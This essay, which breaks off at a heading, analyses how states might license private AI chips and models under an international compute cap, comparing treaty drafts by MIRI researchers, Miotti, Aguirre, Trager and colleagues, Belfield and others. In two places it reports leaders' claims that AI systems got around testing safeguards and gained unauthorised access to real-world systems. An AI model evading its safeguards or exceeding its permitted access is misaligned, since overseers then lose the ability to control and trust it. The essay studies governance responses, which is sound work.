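# Licensing private use of AI chips and models under an international capability limit

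## What is to be limited and what is to be licensed

Several proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would have states agree on a limit to what AI systems may be able to do, while private firms continue to build and sell AI below that limit. Any such agreement must specify what a firm may still own, run and sell, and with whose permission. Private firms hold most of what a limit would affect. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, notes that companies design nearly all of the most powerful models, train them on privately made chips and run them in commercial data centres.

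A capability limit is an agreed international ceiling on how capable AI systems may be. A licence is conditional permission from a public authority to hold or use something, and the authority can suspend or withdraw the permission.

States could regulate the uses of AI instead, and some already do. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans social scoring. Baker objects that a list of forbidden uses deals mainly with people who misuse a system, and does much less about a system that malfunctions or slips out of its developer's control while doing something the law allows. Heads of government and other leaders have since raised this concern in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

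### The assets

An AI asset is anything a firm needs to build or run advanced AI. Some of these assets are physical. Chips do the arithmetic, and a large model needs many thousands of them running at once. Data centres supply the power, cooling and fast connections that let those chips work as a single machine. Chip factories determine how many chips will exist next year and who can buy them.

The other items are digital: model weights, training code and data. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without its developer's help. Training code contains the developer's methods, including techniques for getting more out of each chip. Data is the text, images, recordings and worked examples used to train the model.

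According to Baker, chips appeal to regulators because an authority can count, track and withhold them. A small number of companies also dominate the supply chain. Model weights are files and have none of these advantages. A thief can copy them without removing the original and send the copy across a border over a network.

Firms use these assets for training, post-training and inference. In training, a computer runs data through the model, compares the model's predictions with the real data and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. Post-training is further training of a model that already works. Developers might give it examples of good answers, or reward it when its code passes a test. This turns a system that merely continues text into an assistant or an agent. Inference means running the finished model to get answers or actions from it.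 A firm can do one of these without the others. For example, a cloud company may run weights trained by somebody else, and a start-up may post-train a downloaded model. A licensing authority therefore has to decide which of these activities need permission.

### Why drafters count computation

A capability limit is hard to apply directly, because nobody can reliably tell before training what a model will be able to do. From small trial runs, developers can forecast fairly well how far a larger model's average prediction error will fall, but they cannot infer from this whether the model will be able to, for example, find unknown flaws in banking software. They can test for that after training, but by then the weights exist and somebody may already have copied them. Tests can also miss an ability that better prompts or tools would have brought out. Testing partway through training helps, but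 developers still find an ability only once the model has it.

The amount of computation, by contrast, is something a firm can state in advance. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and the total for a training run is roughly

C = n × r × u × t

where n is the number of chips, r is the number of operations each chip can perform per second, u is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Take 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second, and run them at 40 percent of full speed for 100 days. The total comes to about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A second estimate starts from the model. For a standard design, C is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6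 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector who can see both the data centre and the developer's records can check one figure against the other.

Drafters who want a capability limit usually write a compute cap, meaning a maximum amount of computation that anyone may use to train a model. A compute threshold is also a set amount of computation, but a firm may train above it if it takes on extra duties. *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an opinion article published in The Indian Express in late September 2026, argued for a threshold, with independent testing for models above an agreed amount of computation and advance notice of large training runs.

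Computation remains an imperfect stand-in for capability. A cap on it may stop a large model that would have been harmless, or let through a smaller one that becomes dangerous after heavy post-training or because better methods get more out of the same computation. Baker accepts that states would have to revise any threshold as the technology advances, and they would also have to revise a cap.

### The rights inside ownership

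Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of separate rights. Title is legal ownership. Possession is physical control, and use is the right to operate the asset. Transfer is the right to sell, lease, lend or export it, and income is the right to keep what it earns. In the computing business, different parties routinely hold different rights to the same asset. A company that rents chips by the hour can use them without having title or possession, and a data-centre operator may possess racks of chips that belong to a customer.

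A state can therefore leave ownership alone and license the rest, as American export controls already do. Nvidia owns its unsold H200 processors, but the US government has allowed their sale to China only under licence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). In November 2026 the US Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Remote access is a form of use in which the customer rents time on a machine and no chip crosses a border. The same rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, as the news aggregator Head Topics reported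 in *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

Under these rules, the owners keep their title but lose some customers and income. The US government designed the rules to keep chips from a rival, and they do not cap anyone's capabilities, so the example shows only that the legal tool exists.

The lightest form of licensing under a capability limit would require a licence for only one use, such as a training run above a certain size. A firm would keep its data centre and all its earnings from ordinary inference. A stricter form would also require a licence for possession, so that only approved facilities could hold large clusters of chips or the weights of certain models. The strictest option would be for the state or an international body to take ownership of the chips and weights.

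### From treaty to statute to licence

A treaty binds the states that join it but does not usually bind companies directly, so each state has to pass a statute. The statute might forbid training above the cap without permission and set penalties. A licence then applies the statute to one firm, specifying which data centre it covers, how many chips the firm may use there, and what it must report each month. Any of these steps can fail. A government may sign the treaty and never legislate, or pass a strict law and give the regulator no staff.

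A treaty could also impose duties on corporations directly rather than through states. Baker says this is less common in international law and that states would probably still have to enforce the duties.

The treaty also determines whose permission a firm needs. Under one arrangement Baker describes, a state would only have to notify the other parties before a large training run begins, so the decision would remain with that state. Under another, the other parties or a treaty body would have to approve the run, so a firm would have to wait for a vote abroad instead of dealing only with its national authority. He also describes a middle course in which international rules address whether a country's own oversight meets an agreed standard, and the national regulator decides on individual systems.

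A state can also start with national rules, before any treaty exists. The American chip rules, for example, rest on domestic law alone. A treaty would add an assurance that competitors in other countries face the same limit.

### Where the talks stand

As of late November 2026, states have not agreed on any such ceiling. MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) reports that in September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. So far, governments have produced declarations and a bilateral dialogue.

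The broadest declaration that touches on capability is the September 2026 call published by the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, who launched it with Norway's prime minister. Twenty-two leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission, supported it at its launch. Among other things, they asked United Nations members to explore an institution that could verify compliance and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This is closer to a capability limit than anything else governments have signed this year, but it still falls well short of one, because crossing a threshold would lead only to a meeting and the leaders did not say where the thresholds are. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among its supporters.

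Stubb told POLITICO that he would personally prefer a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Such a body could be slow to set up. Baker notes that more than ten years passed between the first UN discussions on supervising nuclear material and the agency's statute.

In Aguirre (2026), *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, the head of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asked every country to license AI companies both before they develop a system and before they release it. He also wanted a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. His proposal combines licensing with a capability limit, which no government statement has done since.

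Britain and France did sign a later text, along with seven other governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. That text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, commits its signatories to safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Developers also promised mechanisms for shutting down their models. Such an arrangement could develop into a licensing authority, but the declaration does not require licences or set a capability limit. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

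Washington and Beijing did not sign in Paris, but they have a separate channel. They held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, then announced another exchange for November and a line for reporting AI incidents to each other. Both governments, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The incident line was not yet working by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cited Reuters.

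Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, though VOA found no mention of this in any written statement. UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that officials had set the next round of the US-China AI dialogue for 27 November. Trump's position on regulation is unclear. He has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but Mint cites a Fox News report in which he said that both he and Xi want regulations.

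UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework by next year, with independent oversight, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Two days later, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) that a General Assembly committee had approved a Russian resolution against the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations. The vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, and the full Assembly is due to consider the text in December. Although the resolution would not limit anything, it suggests that much of the Assembly would resist a treaty under which firms from a few rich countries hold all the licences.

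Proposals for an actual limit differ over who should own AI assets. One would let firms own and run them privately below a fixed compute cap. A second would have each state license its own firms while an international body certifies the national regimes. A third would put the most dangerous assets under state or international ownership. Critics reject a licensed cap altogether. The disagreements are about whether a licence can control a file as it controls a machine, what earlier treaties show about licensed private business, what national AI laws can already do, and what a state owes owners whose rights it restricts.

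## Private ownership below a fixed compute cap

The first of these proposals combines a compute cap with private ownership. Firms would keep their chips, data centres and existing models, and could still sell what they make with them, as long as supervisors were able to check that no forbidden training was under way.

Developers cannot forecast a model's abilities, so a state that wants to avoid a dangerous model has to cap compute some way below the level at which one might appear. Supporters also think most of the danger comes from creating more capable systems. A company that runs an older model to answer customers' questions adds little to that danger, whoever owns the machines. A treaty that stops large training runs can therefore leave much of the industry in business. This should make the treaty easier to join, because governments do not have to buy or seize the industry's equipment,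 customers keep the services they already use, and member states get access to chips that outsiders cannot buy.

Miotti (2023), then at the AI company Conjecture, drafted the idea as a treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Most of his articles are only a few sentences long, and he left the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) added much of the missing detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which has fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think developers are not on track to make such a system safe, and that the halt might therefore have to last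 decades. They accept that governments are unwilling to sign such an agreement today, and describe their numbers as best guesses.

### What the MIRI draft bans and what it permits

Article IV prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs of less than 10^22 FLOP need no permission, and runs in between need approval.

Before the run starts, the state hosting it reports it to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would administer the agreement. The report must include all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors representing the United States and China, on site at the data centre, must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or ask for changes. The inspectors also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can order a pause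 if it sees worrying abilities.

This amounts to a demanding licence, because a firm would have to show its code and data to inspectors from a rival country. The draft bars the inspectors from taking away data or storage devices, but Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information as a risk of their plan.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a lighter procedure in which a single international agency makes the decision. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved, although the agency can extend the period. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, a run cannot start until two rival governments have both approved it.

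The draft treats existing models separately. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Some of their weights are public, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable. The draft instead limits how far anyone may change them. It counts any further training of a pre-agreement model as post-training, bans post-training runs of more than 10^23 FLOP, and applies the approval procedure to those between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP.

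The technical body may also grant exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exception can allow a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP, or make approval the default for a smaller run. The United States and China can each veto an exception.

Two other provisions affect how secure a permission would be. Article II treats unauthorised training beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an authority would not have to prove what the developer intended. Under Article III, the head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, approves it. A firm's planned run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP could therefore suddenly exceed the limit.

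### Who may own the chips

Article I lets only parties to the agreement own or operate AI chips and chip-making capacity that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. The parties are states, so this could be read as reserving all such chips for governments.

Scher and colleagues explain in their note to Article V that chips have to be in monitored facilities but that governments need not own them. A large data centre can stay where it is, with its existing private owner. Someone with a small cluster might have to move the chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could offer to buy chips from owners who would rather sell. Article I is therefore best understood as a rule about countries, so a private firm may own a large cluster if the state where it operates has joined the agreement.

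The firm keeps title to its chips and most of its income. It loses some control over where it may hold them, and it needs approval to use them for larger training runs or to transfer them. Article VI adds a presumption in favour of chip sales between member countries and against sales to outsiders. The technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards, and the Executive Council could limit how many the world produces each year. Chip makers would keep their factories but might not be allowed to run them at full capacity.

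Private ownership also lasts only as long as the state's membership. Under Article XV, a state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice. During that time, it must either move its large chip clusters to a foreign site approved by the Executive Council or make them permanently inoperable. A firm that had followed every rule could lose its equipment because its government decided to leave, and Article XV does not provide for compensation.

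### A firm with 50,000 chips

Suppose a company owns a data centre with 50,000 H100s and sells access to a model that it trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP before the agreement. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, which puts the cost of the hardware at roughly $1.6 billion.

The draft covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, and this one is well above that threshold. The company's government must enter the cluster in a register and submit the register to the technical body within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The government must then update it at least every 90 days. Monitoring should begin much sooner, because the rollout plan starts on the first day with clusters of more than 10,000 chips. The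 state has these duties, so a national law would have to make the company supply the information.

If the company wants to sell 5,000 chips to a buyer in another member country, its government must give at least 14 days' notice. The technical body must approve the transfer before the chips move, and its inspectors may watch. Broken chips count as working ones until the body certifies their destruction, and the company may not sell them for parts without permission.

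Meanwhile, the company keeps selling inference from its old model. It can adapt the model for customers with post-training runs of up to 10^22 FLOP without approval, and with runs of up to 10^23 FLOP if the inspectors agree.

The same data centre could break the main rule very quickly. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips work in FP8, a compact 8-bit number format, and reach 50 percent of full speed. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in that format, so each chip delivers about 10^15. For the whole cluster:

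50,000 × 10^15 = 5 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (5 × 10^19) = 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours

It would pass the limit for post-training in a little over half an hour. By comparison, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. This is one reason the draft leaves clusters of that size alone. Their owners could carry out an illegal run, but only very slowly.

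These figures are also why the draft relies on monitoring how chips are used. Chips that serve customers during the day could train a prohibited model overnight, and knowing who owns them would not help an inspector detect it. Public ownership would not remove the problem, because a government's 50,000 chips would be just as fast, and other governments would want to know what it was doing with them. The draft therefore also covers military and intelligence data centres, although it allows less intrusive checks there.

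Article VII requires continuous verification on site because monthly inspections would catch violations far too late. The technical body could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. It could also ask the operator to declare what the chips are doing, then rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Another option is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does, so a cluster with slow connections can serve customers but is of little use for training.

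Some private businesses already operate under this kind of supervision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American meat producers may not slaughter animals unless federal inspection staff are present. But an AI company would face an additional risk, because the operator has to switch off the chips if the technical body decides that it cannot determine what they are doing. The company's income would then depend on how good the inspectors' tools were, even if it had done nothing wrong.

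Nobody knows how much computation it would take to build a superintelligence, so the 5.6 hours is not an estimate of the time needed. To reach 10^27 FLOP, for example, the same cluster would have to run for more than seven months, which would give other states some time to react.

### Other places to draw the line

Miotti also set his ban at 10^24 FLOP, but he counted 32-bit operations, while the MIRI draft uses 16-bit operations as its reference. The more important difference is that his Article II makes no exception for existing models. States would prohibit the possession, transfer and use of systems above the line as well as their development, so the company in the example would have to give up its model. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers and users would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. Each state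 would write the detailed rules. Miotti would also ban human-level AI, however little computation it needed.

ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti now leads, followed in 2024 with *A Narrow Path*, a plan that adds national licensing of AI developers to international limits on computation.

Anthony Aguirre draws the line much higher in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025). The essay argues that AI systems are inherently unpredictable because developers cannot reliably determine how a system will pursue its goals. Its appendixes give an example with caps of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for inference. The second cap limits the computing power a system may use while running, which the MIRI draft does not do directly. The company with 50,000 chips could run one system on its entire cluster and use only half of this allowance.

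Aguirre would start with the United States. The government would ask companies to stop any run that might exceed the training cap, and within about a year it would require them to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. An agreement with China and other chip-making countries would follow, along with an international agency that could lower or raise the caps.

Below the caps, Aguirre's requirements depend on how many of three properties a system is strong in: autonomy (it can carry out long tasks with little supervision), generality (it can do many things it wasn't specifically trained to do) and intelligence (it matches human experts at what it does best). A system that is strong in none of these needs no permission. If it is strong in two, the developer must register the training with a national authority and, before release, get approval for a safety case (a documented argument that the risk of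 major harm stays below an authorised level). If it is strong in all three, the authority must approve a safety and security plan before training begins, and the finished system must have an off switch that nobody can remove. Aguirre rates GPT-4 as strong only in generality. An agent that writes and tests software for hours at an expert's level would probably count as strong in all three.

He combines these licences with liability. The developer and operator of a system that is strong in all three respects would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if they had taken reasonable care, and a victim could claim the full amount from either. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence. Ordinary fault-based liability would apply instead if a firm showed that its system was weak, narrow, passive or safe, or if the system stayed below a computation threshold set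 at no more than a tenth of the caps. This would give companies a financial reason to build less dangerous systems than their licences allow.

Aguirre (2025, *Chapter 8*) proposes building the licence into the chip to enforce the caps. A regulator would authorise a certain amount of computation, and the chip would stop after using that amount unless the regulator authorised more. The regulator could switch a model off by not renewing the authorisation.

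| Proposal | What it forbids | What it asks below the ban | Models already above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Systems above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^21: proof of safeguards under national rules | Nobody may keep or use them |
| Scher and colleagues | New training above 10^24 FLOP; post-training of older models above 10^23 | Above 10^22: full report, approved techniques, written consent of US and Chinese inspectors | Firms may keep and run them |
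| Keep the Future Human | Training above 10^27 FLOP; inference above 10^20 FLOP per second | Above 10^25: registration; further approvals and liability according to the system's abilities | Nobody may run them |

Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times higher than the other two. This reflects a different judgement about how much safety margin is needed, which no measurement could settle. His proposal would disrupt existing business far less, and he expects in Keep the Future Human that "Tool AI would still be an enormous industry". But it would also let developers come much closer to whatever level turns out to be dangerous.

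### A cap below models already in use

The industry has already passed the proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues describe their limit as slightly below the computation used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. They mention DeepSeek-V3, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. But these models needed relatively little computation. The model with 400 billion weights from the earlier calculation needs about 36 times as much as the draft allows. A developer that had built data centres for training runs of that size could no longer use them for that purpose.

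Scher and colleagues reply that the limit has to be low because nobody knows at what level the danger starts. If states wait until a developer has trained a dangerous model, they will have to supervise everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains models. They add that arms treaties have often set limits below what the parties already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads.

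In one respect, the comparison makes Scher and colleagues' plan look worse than it is, since AI companies would not have to scrap anything and customers could keep using the models they already had. This advantage would last a year or two, then weaken because the company could not train a successor of the same size. The model in the example took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and the largest permitted update is 10^23, or one three-hundredth of that. The company could teach the model new tasks and some new facts, but could not rebuild it. Scher and colleagues expect that better methods will by then make a model trained at the limit more capable than one of that size today. However, only methods discovered before the agreement would help much, because the agreement would stop most research into new ones.

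A more serious difficulty is that the draft assumes the old models are safe to leave running. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing systems did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much through inference alone. They warned that if this changed, inference would need more invasive controls, and that it was unclear how difficult those would be. A year later, the leaders who joined the Finnish president's call wrote about AI systems that had got around safeguards and broken into real-world systems. This makes it harder to assume that every model trained before the deadline is harmless, though it does not show that these systems could help to build a superintelligence. A treaty negotiated now would probably have to include some supervision of inference, which would leave owners less freedom than the 2025 text promises.

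A higher cap, such as Aguirre's, would avoid most of the disruption to business, but it would not reduce the risk from running existing models, except those that exceed one of his caps.

### The research ban

Article VIII restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored data centres, more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. The technical body would decide which projects to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. States would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue if it did not advance general abilities.

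To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and states could track where those researchers work. Under Article IX, each country would also need an agency that could punish violations.

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They include them because a cap on computation limits only one of the two things that make AI more capable. They cite an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, from 2024, that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If C is the amount needed today, the amount needed after t years is

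C ÷ 3^t

At this rate, an ability that requires 10^24 FLOP today would require only 10^22 in a little over four years. Developers could then reach it without asking for permission, and 16 unregistered H100s could do in a week what now takes them two years. The authorities could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but to keep the same level of control they would have to lower the threshold from 16 chips to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. Eventually they would need to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

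Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of normal progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need so few chips that a compute cap would offer little protection.

The ban would have considerable drawbacks. General methods and applications are hard to separate, because a technique that trains a better language model may also train a better medical one. Banning more efficient chips would keep data centres using more electricity than necessary and take away much of chip designers' business. The ban also raises a constitutional problem in the United States. The law on nuclear secrets already treats some information as restricted from the moment somebody thinks of it, even outside government. A 1979 case about an article on the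 hydrogen bomb might have led the Supreme Court to rule on whether this violates freedom of speech, but the government dropped the case.

Scher and colleagues answer that the number of people affected would be fairly small. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom only some hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. States would watch those critical staff most closely. The prohibition would apply to many more people because it also covers teaching and publishing. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and about a million work at the main chip companies, though only a fraction of them do restricted research.

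The alternative is to let research continue and lower the cap as methods improve. Miotti provides for a review of the thresholds at least once a year, and Keep the Future Human gives the international agency power to reduce them. If the factor of three is right, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10^23 after one year and 10^23 after two to have the same effect. The burden would fall on everyone who owns chips rather than on researchers, since a licensed firm would lose two-thirds of its allowance every year. Inspectors would also have to find ever smaller clusters.

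This is the best argument for restricting research under a plan that leaves chips in private hands, because private ownership of a few powerful chips is tolerable only while a few chips cannot do much. But the argument depends on how well the ban works. Scher and colleagues admit that work on alternative approaches might involve only a few people with commonly available hardware, which would be hard to detect. If the ban slowed progress from a factor of three per year to a factor of 1.2, the hundredfold fall from 10^24 to 10^22 would take about 25 years instead of four, but if it slowed progress only to a factor of two, the fall would take less than seven. States would then have accepted all the burdens of the ban for an extra two or three years, and they would still have to keep lowering the cap.

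## National licences certified by an international body

A second group of proposals would let firms keep training larger models if their own state licenses them under rules that meet an international standard. An international body would check how well each state supervises its firms but would not supervise the firms directly.

One argument for this arrangement is that it is hard to get rival states to accept each other's inspectors. Under the MIRI draft, a firm must show its code and data to officials of a competing power before a large run, whereas with certification it shows them only to its own government. The national regulator can also act quickly because it need not wait for a vote abroad. A small group of states could begin without a new treaty, since each would enforce the standard through its own laws. Firms would earn money from new models as well as old ones, so governments would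 probably meet less opposition at home.

States could write a capability limit into the standard. Certified states would then have to refuse a licence for any run above that limit, and could license the rest. However, most of these proposals use computation only to set a threshold above which extra duties apply, and still need someone to judge whether a particular model is too dangerous.

### From the standard to the certificate

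Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) describe the mechanism in detail in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft. The group's proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would deal only with civilian AI, which excludes anything a state builds under its direct authority for purposes such as defence or intelligence. The group expects progress on military AI to be slower.

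The IAIO would first write minimum standards together with national regulators. Each state would then put the standards into law and give a regulator the power to issue licences. Trager and colleagues sketch three of these:

- A model licence covers the development and release of any model trained with more than, for example, 10^24 FLOP. The developer describes its training method, data and hardware in advance, and the developer or an outside party assesses the risks.
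- A firm licence covers companies that train with more than a set amount of computation. They must show that their systems are secure and that they have followed the rules in the past.
- A data-centre licence covers sites with more than, for example, 1,000 advanced chips. The operator must account for every chip it buys, report customers who train frontier models, and refuse computing power to unlicensed firms and projects.

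Under these example figures, a site just below the chip threshold could host a run that needs a model licence, with no licensed operator to report it. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 1,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than 12 days. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators might measure a site's total computing speed instead of counting chips, and watch for developers who split a run between sites.

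Next, the IAIO audits whether the state has adopted the standard in law and can reliably enforce it. The audit follows the model of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, which assesses both what a country's laws require and whether its system achieves 11 defined outcomes. A state that passes receives a certificate.

Certification matters because it affects trade. Certified states would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to export chips and models to them. Trager and colleagues would consider making these restrictions a condition of certification. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement normally takes political will, and each government would rather leave it to others. If the restrictions are in every member's law, a government that wants to spare the offender has to get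 the rules changed.

### What aviation and shipping lend to the idea

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well states oversee aviation and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. China accepts foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet ICAO standards. In shipping, the International Maritime Organization also audits states, and ports can detain or turn away ships from states that fall short.

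The audits can lead to help as well as punishment. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff, and the country resolved a serious safety concern. Trager and colleagues want the IAIO to offer similar support. A small state without its own experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms, though the state would still impose any penalties.

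The comparison with aviation is weaker for border checks. A foreign aircraft has to land at an airport, where officials can see which country it comes from. A customs officer inspecting a car or a medicine cannot tell whether it was designed with an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, and point to systems that trace timber from forest to shop. An AI version would need reliable records from every supplier, including those with a reason to hide which model they used.

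The permanent members of the UN Security Council broadly share an interest in safe aviation, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that their interests in AI diverge somewhat. A government might use an audit to learn what a rival's companies can do. Even setting the standard could reveal secrets. A regulator that knows about a much more efficient training method might want to lower the computation threshold, which would alert everyone else that such a method exists. The IAIO could accept the regulator's recommendation without the technical explanation, but other states would then have less reason to follow it.

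### Belfield's agency and the supply of chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) ties the system more closely to chips. He begins with national rules for training runs above a threshold, which was around 10^26 FLOP when he wrote. At first, a company would only notify its government before a run. Later, it might have to make a safety case and wait for approval. Regulators would receive reports on chip use at large data centres, and could eventually decide whether a company may release a finished model. A company that refused oversight would not be allowed to accumulate the chips for a frontier run.

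Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to harmonise these national regimes, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. The IAIO would certify states, while Belfield's agency would also monitor firms and computing clusters, and might inspect them itself. He considers this a difference of degree. The agency could begin by checking whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, then test remote monitoring, and only later send auditors into data centres. The IAEA also grew in stages, and its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

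The third part is a Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield compares to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without a certified regime for frontier AI could not import advanced chips. To make this enforceable, members would give each chip a unique identity and enter it in a registry, follow it from owner to owner, and audit a random selection. (Belfield also proposes an allied public-private partnership to carry out frontier training.)

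Chip exports have already depended on the buyer's country. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule" divided the world into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies. The Trump administration signalled that it would repeal the rule before it took effect. Under Belfield's agreement, a country would instead earn access by supervising AI firms, and no government could change the terms alone.

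Belfield's plan depends on frontier AI continuing to need more computation. He says the case for it would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to train across scattered sites. He also intends his threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few systems. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a model trained two years from now with just under 10^26 FLOP would match one that needs about 9 × 10^26 today, and it would not need approval. Trager and colleagues would adjust their threshold for better algorithms, which avoids this problem, but each year more firms would need a licence.

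### A treaty that allows development on conditions

A state with certified rules could still approve a dangerous training run. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a treaty that would add international oversight. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

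This limit is conditional, since a developer may cross the threshold and continue for as long as the audits go well. But it is hard to know when an audit has gone well. Scholefield and colleagues describe the testing of AI models as an immature science, in which rewording a prompt can significantly change the result. They quote the UK institute's view that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe.

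Much therefore depends on whether a model must be shown to be dangerous before it is stopped, or shown to be safe before it can proceed. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Luca Righetti's position with that of Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil. Righetti suggests designing tests that would convince policymakers a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. A model's ability to answer biology questions does not show that it can give such help. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. With today's tests, their rule could stop nearly every run above the threshold, so the treaty would work much like a compute cap. Under Righetti's approach, the institutes would intervene less often, but they might miss a danger for which nobody had designed a test.

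Belfield lists ten countries and the European Union's AI Office, but not China, as members of the international network of institutes. If China stayed outside, the network could pause runs in member countries while Chinese developers continued theirs.

### Allies first, or the two rivals first

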